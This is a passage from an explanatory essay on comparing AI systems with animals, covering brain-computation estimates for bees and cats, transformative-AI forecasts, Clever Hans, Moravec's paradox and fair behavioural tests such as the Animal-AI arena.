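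Bees may need few examples because they inherit much of what they know. Marshall and Barron report that bees can fly without practice and can navigate after only about 20 minutes of flight around the hive. Parts of the insect brain are specialised from the start, for instance to work out direction from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. Marshall is affiliated with Opteran, a robotics company, so he has an interest in the case for insect brains. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers disagree about whether to count the hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind such a brain as training. If it counts, the bee has had more training than any other system in the comparison.

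An insect can inherit only a limited amount of information, though. Moravec put an insect's genome at a few hundred million bits, or a few tens of megabytes. He thought this was enough to specify every connection in a nervous system of 100,000 neurons, and concluded that insects seemed to be hardwired from birth. The bees in the maze are evidence against a claim that strong, since no genome could have prepared them to match photographs on a wall.

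Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Shor's post that the advantage carried over to larger systems should be closer to a factor of 20 than 1,000. He gave three reasons. Bees also use their eyes for other things, such as judging depth and movement. They would probably cope better than the network with unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as stylised ones. And a bee that lands on the wrong picture may have wanted to do something else, so it might recognise 90% of the pictures and still score 60%. This difference between competence and performance applies to any test where the experimenter can't tell the subject what to do.

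Shah called his figure of 20 a wild guess, and the experiment doesn't support 20 over 10 or 50. But his reasons for lowering the factor are good.

### From a bee to a forecast

Shor made the calculation to test an assumption in a well-known forecast. In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra tried to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to raise world economic growth from 2 or 3% a year to 20 or 30%. As Epoch AI explains, the framework treats computation as the main bottleneck, so the forecast depends on how much computation a transformative system would need and when someone could afford it.

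Cotra assumed that such a system would need about as much computation as a human brain. To check this, she compared existing systems with animals of similar computing power. A vision model seemed about as capable as a bee at visual tasks. A program that played the video game StarCraft also used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* responds, "Impressive at what?" Cotra then assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than nature, which raised Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 10¹⁶.

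In Shor's comparison, by contrast, the network was 1,000 times more efficient than the bee. Dividing Carlsmith's whole range by 1,000 gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a transformative system. When Shor put this range into Cotra's model and changed nothing else, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Because the estimate was so uncertain, Shor advised readers not to go that far and suggested 2045. Shah, using his factor of 20, also arrived at about 2045.

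Extending the comparison from bees to people needs more support than either of them could give. As Shah himself noted, a network built for one small task can leave out nearly everything a bee's brain does, but a system that could transform the economy would need many abilities at once, so it could leave out much less.

Cotra's original median now looks too late to many people. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the AI boom, but says a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. This doesn't show that the calculation about bees was right, because the forecast also depended on guesses about the price of computing, spending and progress in algorithms, and an error in any of these could have made the date too late.

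### As many parameters as a cat has synapses

By 2024 the comparison had moved up to cats. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes LeCun's calculation that a house cat has about 800 million neurons with 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion synapses in all. OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4, but reports described it as eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. LeCun asked why such systems weren't as smart as a cat, which can remember, plan complex actions and understand the physical world. He concluded that AI was still "missing something conceptually big".

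Shane and LeCun use size to support opposite explanations. Shane says AI fails to understand what people want partly because it has a "tiny little worm brain", which suggests that a bigger one would do better. LeCun argues that size can't be what's missing from systems that are already as big as a cat's brain.

His argument works only if a parameter does about as much as a synapse. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, objects that a synapse, together with the branching cells it connects, is much more complicated than one number in a network. If a synapse did the work of 100 parameters, GPT-4 would be about 1% the size of a cat's brain and might fall short of a cat simply because it was too small.

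Biological neurons are also more complicated than artificial ones. Quanta Magazine reports that reproducing the behaviour of a single biological neuron takes a network of five to eight layers. One neuron in a maggot has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, but it only signals how far the body has stretched. The cell is elaborate, but an engineer might do the same job with one sensor and a few lines of code. The effort needed to copy a cell exactly may therefore be a poor guide to the effort needed to do its job.

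Another objection, from readers of Language Log, is that much of a cat's brain keeps its heart beating and coordinates its legs, whereas a language model has no body to run. If anything, this makes LeCun's puzzle harder, because the cat must remember and plan with only part of its 1.6 trillion synapses.

The same model can also match different animals depending on whether we compare parameters or operations. GPT-3.5 has 175 billion parameters, about 11% of the number of synapses in a cat's brain. A standard language model uses each parameter for roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so GPT-3.5 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If it writes 50 tokens a second, it needs 1.75 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Shor's values for a neuron and a synapse give about 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for a cat, so GPT-3.5 would perform about 1.4 times as many operations as the cat. If it wrote half as fast, it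 would perform fewer than the cat, even though what it had learned would be the same.

For the same reason, a model's size is a poor guide to the errors it will make. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games once it could keep its earlier reasoning, though its number of parameters had not changed. LeCun's conclusion may still be right, but it needs evidence from behavioural tests of what cats and models can do.

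### Uses for a rough estimate

An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of 1,000 is too imprecise to distinguish a bee's brain from a cat's, but it can still be useful for forecasting. Shor's factor of 1,000 moved Cotra's median by 15 years, a large shift that still leaves a date people can discuss and plan around. Shor took the result as mild support for Cotra's general approach, because a factor of a million or a billion would have made it hopeless to reason from brains to machines.

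Counts of neurons and synapses are more reliable for planning a simulation, because the computer has to store and update each one. Modha estimated that a near real-time simulation on the scale of the human cortex would need 4 petabytes of memory and a computer capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second. An engineer could use these figures to plan the hardware, but they don't establish whether the simulation would think.

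Animal brains can also show that a task doesn't require much computation. Marshall and Barron use the bee to argue that a robot should be able to find its way around without an enormous model or a link to a data centre. Their argument needs only an upper limit on the bee brain's computation, not an accurate conversion. With all of Carlsmith's values at the high end, a whole bee brain comes to about 10¹² FLOP/s, which a single modern graphics card can exceed. If those ranges are anywhere near right, engineers already have enough computing power for a machine that forages like a bee, but they don't yet have the program.

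## Comparing machines with animals by behaviour

We cannot tell what an animal or a machine can do just by counting its neurons or operations. Behavioural tests examine this directly, but they can also mislead, as they did in Berlin in 1904 with a horse called Clever Hans.

### The horse that seemed to count

Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed to add, read, name the day of the week for a given date and pick the wrong note out of a chord. Several zoologists believed his abilities were real, and experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was not cheating, and Hans sometimes answered other people too.

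In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes comparing questions whose answers the questioner knew with ones he could not answer himself. For the sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number to Hans, so that only the horse could know both.

| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
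| Find a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans's admirers excused such failures by saying that he noticed when a questioner was ignorant and lost respect for him. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of question, so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the difference.

He then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of tests when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had been less clear, because in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peeped round the edge. Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful tests and 24% of the tests where he certainly saw nothing. Von Osten counted both groups as "not seen", which gives 53% and makes it look as if Hans could answer without seeing the questioner.

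The cue was a tiny movement of the head. People bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they relaxed, their heads jerked up, and he stopped. When Pfungst asked for 13 but deliberately stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. Pfungst later took the horse's role in a laboratory, with 25 people who did not know what he was looking for. All but two made involuntary movements of this kind, usually of less than a millimetre.

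Hans could not count, but he could read movements that careful observers had missed. An animal can pick up such cues even in a blind test. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner did not know the answers, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four answers.

Removing the picture from the medical questions was a similar control for language models. Such controls can also confirm an ability. Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew more than 200 words, had to fetch named objects from another room, where he could not see his owner or the experimenter. He brought the right one 37 times out of 40.

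### Explaining behaviour by the lower faculty

Ten years before Hans became famous, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for such cases. The rule, known as Morgan's canon, is that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. His own example was his terrier, Tony, who could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony learn, and knew that he had first lifted the latch by accident while looking out through the railings. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

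The canon favours the correct explanation of Hans, that he was watching for a movement, because this takes a lower faculty than arithmetic. But the canon could not have proved that explanation, because both explanations predicted correct answers at his public shows. The canon is a rule for choosing which explanation to assume until someone finds a test for which the two predict different results. Morgan later added that it does not rule out a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

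Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, recommends the canon for research on machines too. For a language model, this would mean assuming that it used a shortcut or a memorised answer before assuming that it used a general method. But a process that counts as "lower" in an animal may not be lower in a machine. Learning how to add is far easier for a person than memorising every sum up to a thousand, but memorising may be easier for a large network.

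The canon also guards only against crediting a system with too much. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". On this view, a researcher should test the higher and lower explanations against each other without favouring either in advance.

### Why "smarter than a mouse" has no clear meaning

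Morgan's words "higher" and "lower" suggest a ladder, and psychologists used to arrange whole species on one, from fish through frog, rat, cat and monkey to human. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued that this misrepresented evolution. Living species are the tips of branches on a family tree. Cats did not descend from rats, or monkeys from cats, so testing a rat, a cat and a monkey cannot show how intelligence evolved from one stage to the next. The ancestors of mice and of people separated more than 70 million years ago, and both lines have kept evolving since.

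If intelligence has no single scale, "smarter than a mouse" has no meaning until someone chooses the tasks and decides how much each one counts. Suppose a language model scores 90 out of 100 on exam questions and 5 on finding food in an unfamiliar building, while a mouse scores 0 and 95. Both average 47.5 if the tasks count equally. The model scores higher overall if exam questions make up 51% of the total, and the mouse does if they make up 49%. One could avoid choosing weights by calling A smarter than B only if A does at least as well on every task, but then neither the model nor the mouse is smarter.

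This objection applies to Shane's worm and LeCun's cat as statements about intelligence in general, but not to comparisons of a single ability. For instance, a researcher can rank birds by how many food stores they remember, and could put a machine in the same ranking.

### Moravec's paradox

The supposed ladder also misleads people about machines because a machine can do far better than a person on a task near the top and far worse than a mouse on one near the bottom. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could more easily match an adult at draughts or on an intelligence test than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox.

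Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement in animals, so these skills feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is much younger, and people do it slowly and badly, so a machine can match them more easily.

If this is right, older skills should generally be harder to build. Seeing objects is much older than language, yet it seems to need a smaller network. Marshall and Barron report that a leading program for detecting objects in pictures has 10 to 80 million adjustable weights, whereas versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 have 8 to 405 billion, at least 100 times as many. This counts against a simple link between age and difficulty, but it doesn't refute Moravec, because finding objects in a picture is only a small part of what an animal does with its eyes.

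The usual examples are also a biased sample. People remember chess, which is hard for people and easy for machines, and walking, which is easy for people and hard for machines, because these results are surprising. Hardly anyone mentions telling day from night, which is easy for both, or forecasting the weather two months ahead, which is hard for both. A real tendency would also have to appear in a list of tasks chosen without knowing how machines performed on them.

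A third possibility is that the difference comes from the data. People have published an enormous amount of text, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces and touch sensations involved in washing up. Marshall and Barron point out that data for training robots is expensive to collect, and that simulation replaces the cost of experiments with the cost of computing. If scarce data is the main cause, robots should get better at a skill as recordings of it accumulate, however long ago the skill evolved. Evolution may still matter, because an animal that inherits part of a skill needs less data to learn the rest.

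The gap has not disappeared. In the year language models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, V-JEPA 2 still could not reliably pick up an object and put it somewhere else.

### Competence that a test fails to reveal

Researchers who study animals and infants have often underestimated them. Babies watching a puppet show stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that the floating object surprises them. They still drop their toys, but probably because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they don't know that objects fall. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this case to distinguish what a creature knows (its competence) from what it does on a given occasion (its performance).

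Firestone asks for "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for each participant's limits. A study of nested sentences was unfair to machines. In a phrase such as "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although "cabinets" is closer. People did better than language models when there were several layers of nesting, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. According to Millière and Rathkopf, when another researcher put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

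Comparisons using video games can instead be unfair to the human players. Some programs that beat expert players could see the whole map at all times and react faster than any human, so a person who lost to one may still have had the better strategy. Firestone suggests that these advantages may also explain some moves that experts found nonsensical, since a strategy that works with instant reactions could be hopeless without them.

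Animals sometimes still fail after researchers adapt a test to suit them. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers brought one up, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he did not need to speak, his failure was much better evidence of a real difference between chimpanzees and humans than a failure to learn spoken English would have been.

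Firestone's example for machines is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks learned to tell whether shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but did little better than chance at telling whether they were identical. Poor vision could not explain this, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Even the honeybees in the maze had learned to match identical pictures, though in a different test. But *Five Points to Check* later reported that a standard network first trained on ordinary photographs could learn the task, given enough examples, so the nine failures did not reveal a limit of convolutional networks in general.

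### Comparing machines with an imaginary human

Firestone's method works only if the human side of the comparison is accurate. Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. He describes studies in which children sat on a familiar carer's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen. Researchers overlooked this difference because they assumed that human ability did not depend on such support.

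Buckner finds the same bias in the complaint that networks need far more examples than people. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, since human vision takes in about 10 to 12 separate images a second, even though the session seems like one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and with these replays included, he puts the total at tens of thousands.

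This correction is useful, but thousands of views of one toy are much less varied than photographs of thousands of toys. The correction also can't close the largest gaps. AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from Google DeepMind, played more than 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. If Lee had replayed every game 100 times in his head, AlphaGo would still have had 20 times as much practice.

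*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how the bias can affect grammar tests. When people make grammatical mistakes, linguists often blame tiredness or limited memory and still credit the speakers with knowing the rule. If a model has to be nearly perfect to get the same credit, it is being held to a higher standard than people are.

Millière and Rathkopf divide human-centred bias into two kinds. One is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, some models seem to know less grammar when researchers ask them which of two sentences is better than when researchers compare the probabilities the models give to each sentence. Answering the question also requires the model to make a judgement about language and report it as a number. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly describe a model that cannot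 answer a question about another person's false belief in the required format, but gives the right ending a higher probability.

A model may also have too little computation to show what it can do. One experimental model repeats its internal processing a chosen number of times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who wanted to put glow sticks in jars, but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions but "glow sticks" after more, although the model and the question were the same.

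The other bias is to dismiss an ability because the model's method differs from the human one. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining an estimate with a rule about final digits. Millière and Rathkopf think such a method should be judged by whether it works for sums that are new to the model, however strange it is. By that standard, language models' trouble with base 9 arithmetic is better evidence of a weakness than the way they add.

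These arguments could be used to excuse almost any failure. Hans's admirers, for example, excused his by saying that he had lost respect for the questioner. If the format of a question is hiding an ability, changing the format without giving away the answer should reveal it. The prompts with nested sentences did reveal an ability in this way. The excuse about Hans failed this kind of test, because whether he answered correctly depended on what the questioner knew and what Hans could see.

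A dispute about letter puzzles is harder to settle. In these puzzles, a solver might be told that ABC becomes ABE and asked what MNO should become. Some language models matched people on such puzzles but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One team concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting, which language models do badly without a tool. But people also have to count, and they manage. Giving the models a counting tool would show whether they could find the analogy, but a model that needs the tool still has a weakness that most people don't.

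### Children and language models in one arena

The Animal-AI environment is meant to avoid many of these problems by giving every participant the same body in the same place. It is a simulated arena in which a ball-shaped body looks for green and yellow balls, which stand for food, and avoids red zones. In 2019, more than 60 entrants submitted programs to its first contest, the Animal-AI Olympics, without seeing the test tasks beforehand. The 900 tasks, many of which imitate experiments on animals, are divided into ten levels. Level 1 involves moving to food in plain sight, level 8 involves remembering food that has gone out of view, and level 10 involves using objects as tools.

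In 2022 a team led by Konstantinos Voudouris compared the contest programs with children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of these tasks. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation. The children did better when they had to take a detour or keep track of hidden food, and both groups did badly with tools.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that accept images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. After each move, the model received a picture from the body's point of view and replied with commands such as "Turn(90)" or "Go(10)". The models passed some tasks in levels 1 and 2 and had scattered successes in levels 5, 6 and 8, but scored close to zero on most of the rest. They did worse than the 59 children on every level and never beat the ten best contest programs. On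 the first three levels, Mecattaf and colleagues also tried adding a worked example to the prompt, to match a short video the children watched. The example made no clear difference overall, though GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3.

The models had several handicaps compared with the children. They saw one picture after each command, so a model that turned 180 degrees could miss food it passed halfway through the turn. Many models almost lined up with the food and then went past it. They could give at most 30 commands per task, and they started each task with no memory of the others. The children could steer continuously and learn from one task to the next, and they had spent years moving among real objects. Each score is also rough, because it comes from three attempts at each of only four tasks. Mecattaf and colleagues conclude only that the models may lack the physical common sense of children,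 and the results support nothing stronger.

All three models are now more than two years old. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models might do far better, particularly if they could keep a memory of earlier moves. But ARC-AGI-3 uses flat grids, without momentum, hidden objects or a body with a limited view, so its scores can't replace a new run of the Animal-AI tasks. The Animal-AI comparisons also didn't include any animals, so they can show that a model does worse than a group of children, but not how it compares with a mouse.

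### Animals, ghosts and aeroplanes

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that researchers should test AI systems with methods developed for animals. They start from the idea that very different structures might support cognition, by which they mean processes such as learning, memory and decision-making that make behaviour flexible. Researchers already look for these processes in octopuses, bees and even slime moulds, and the paper proposes looking for them in computers too.

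Voudouris and colleagues' main example is a test of whether dogs keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the treat, which seemed to show that they lost track of it. Later work found that the container distracted them, and dogs passed other tests of the same ability. They compare this with language models that get sums such as 100100100 + 999999 wrong. A common number like 100 may be a single token, so the digits don't line up as they would on paper. Models do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

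The paper is less convincing when it compares image classifiers with Clever Hans because they rely on textures and on patterns that people can't see. Hans's cue came from someone who already knew the answer, so it couldn't have helped him with a sum that nobody had worked out. The invisible patterns are in the picture itself and help a network label new photographs correctly. A closer parallel is the diagnosis network that relied on ink doctors had already drawn around suspicious lesions.

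Karpathy doubts that animals are the right comparison. In October 2025, he argued in an essay called *Animals vs Ghosts* and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that developers of language models are not building animals. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has built most of the skill into it. A language model starts by imitating human-written text, and he compares the result to a ghost because it resembles humanity but has no body. He was replying partly to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by reward, who thinks that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

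Karpathy's contrast explains why we should not expect a system that can pass a law exam to have a squirrel's abilities as well. Language models need not acquire skills in the same order as animals. It is less clear that imitating text makes machine errors look alien. The Go program KataGo learned through play and reward, without any text, and still lost to a trick with ring-shaped groups of stones that amateurs can see through.

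Machines and animals can still be compared usefully despite their different origins. Karpathy himself suggests that ghosts may be to animals as aeroplanes are to birds. An engineer can get clear answers by comparing an aeroplane with a bird on speed, range or the ability to land on a branch, but she would learn very little by trying to express the aeroplane's overall worth as a number of sparrows.

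### What a fair comparison has to state

Someone who claims that a language model is worse than a mouse at getting round obstacles should first state the task, including what counts as success. The task might be to reach food behind a transparent wall within two minutes, which requires moving away from the food before moving towards it.

Differences in **body and senses** can also affect the result. The mouse can smell the food and feel the wall with its whiskers, while the model may get only one still picture after each command. Researchers need to either give the model a substitute for the missing information or use a maze where smell and touch don't help the mouse. If they can do neither, they should report the difference as a possible cause of the result.

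The prior experience of the animal and the model also matters. A laboratory mouse may have spent its life in a bare cage, while the model's training data probably included descriptions of this very experiment. Researchers can easily report the number of practice runs, but it is much harder to measure what the mouse inherited through evolution or what the model learned from its training data. They can at least use a layout that is new to both.

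**Motivation** is the condition people most easily forget with machines. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror may still ignore a mark on its face because the mark doesn't bother it. A mouse that has just eaten may sit still. A model does not get hungry, but it may misread the goal or stop early to save words. Researchers can check for this with an easy version of the task that has the food in plain sight and no wall. If the animal or model fails the easy version, its failure on the hard one doesn't show whether it can make a detour.

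The last item is the **controls**. Hiding food under the floor of every passage would prevent the mouse from finding the right one by smell, and moving the wall would reveal whether a model always turns left. The person who places the food should not also handle the mouse or write the model's prompts, because she knows the answer and could unintentionally reveal it, as Hans's questioners did.
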